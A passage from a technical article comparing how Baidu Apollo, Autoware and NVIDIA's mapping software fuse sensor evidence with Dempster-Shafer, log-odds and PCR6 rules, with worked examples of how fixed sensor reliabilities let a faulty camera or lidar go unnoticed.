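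The clearest case is Baidu Apollo, which Tian and colleagues say is in commercial use in self-driving services. *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, an unofficial Chinese guide to the perception code, describes how Dempster-Shafer fusion is used to determine what type of object the sensors have detected and whether it exists. The guide does not establish what software Baidu's own robotaxis run.

The guide lists fixed reliabilities for classifying objects, 0.95 for the front camera and 0.5 for a 64-beam lidar. If these act as ordinary discounts, Dempster's rule gives 0.90 to pedestrian and 0.05 to vehicle when the camera assigns full belief to pedestrian and the lidar assigns full belief to vehicle. A faulty camera would outweigh the lidar by just as much, because its reliability stays at 0.95 when it fails.

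A Kalman filter, not Dempster-Shafer theory, combines the objects' positions. The tilted and shifted lidars that caused many violations in Tian and colleagues' tests mainly put objects in the wrong place, so belief functions that judge type and existence would not directly correct those errors.

Autoware, another open-source driving system, offers Dempster-Shafer theory as an option for combining occupancy grids from several sensors. Autoware Foundation's *autoware probabilistic occupancy grid map* gives "overwrite" as the default method and lists sensor reliabilities as fixed settings, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the example. Autoware Foundation's *synchronized grid map fusion* supports only log-odds for combining grids over time. Log-odds is the standard Bayesian method, which adds up evidence for and against occupancy in a single number. It is also the default in several widely used robot mapping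 programs, including Google Cartographer, according to *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026).

NVIDIA's *Local mapping*, an archived documentation page, describes robot software that offers Dempster's rule and Jøsang's averaging and cumulative fusion. The default is PCR6, which returns conflicting belief to the answers that caused the conflict. For the camera and wrong lidar from the earlier sections, PCR6 gives 0.42 to occupied, 0.57 to free and 0.01 to ignorance, so a robot that relied on the ignorance mass to detect the faulty lidar would get no warning.
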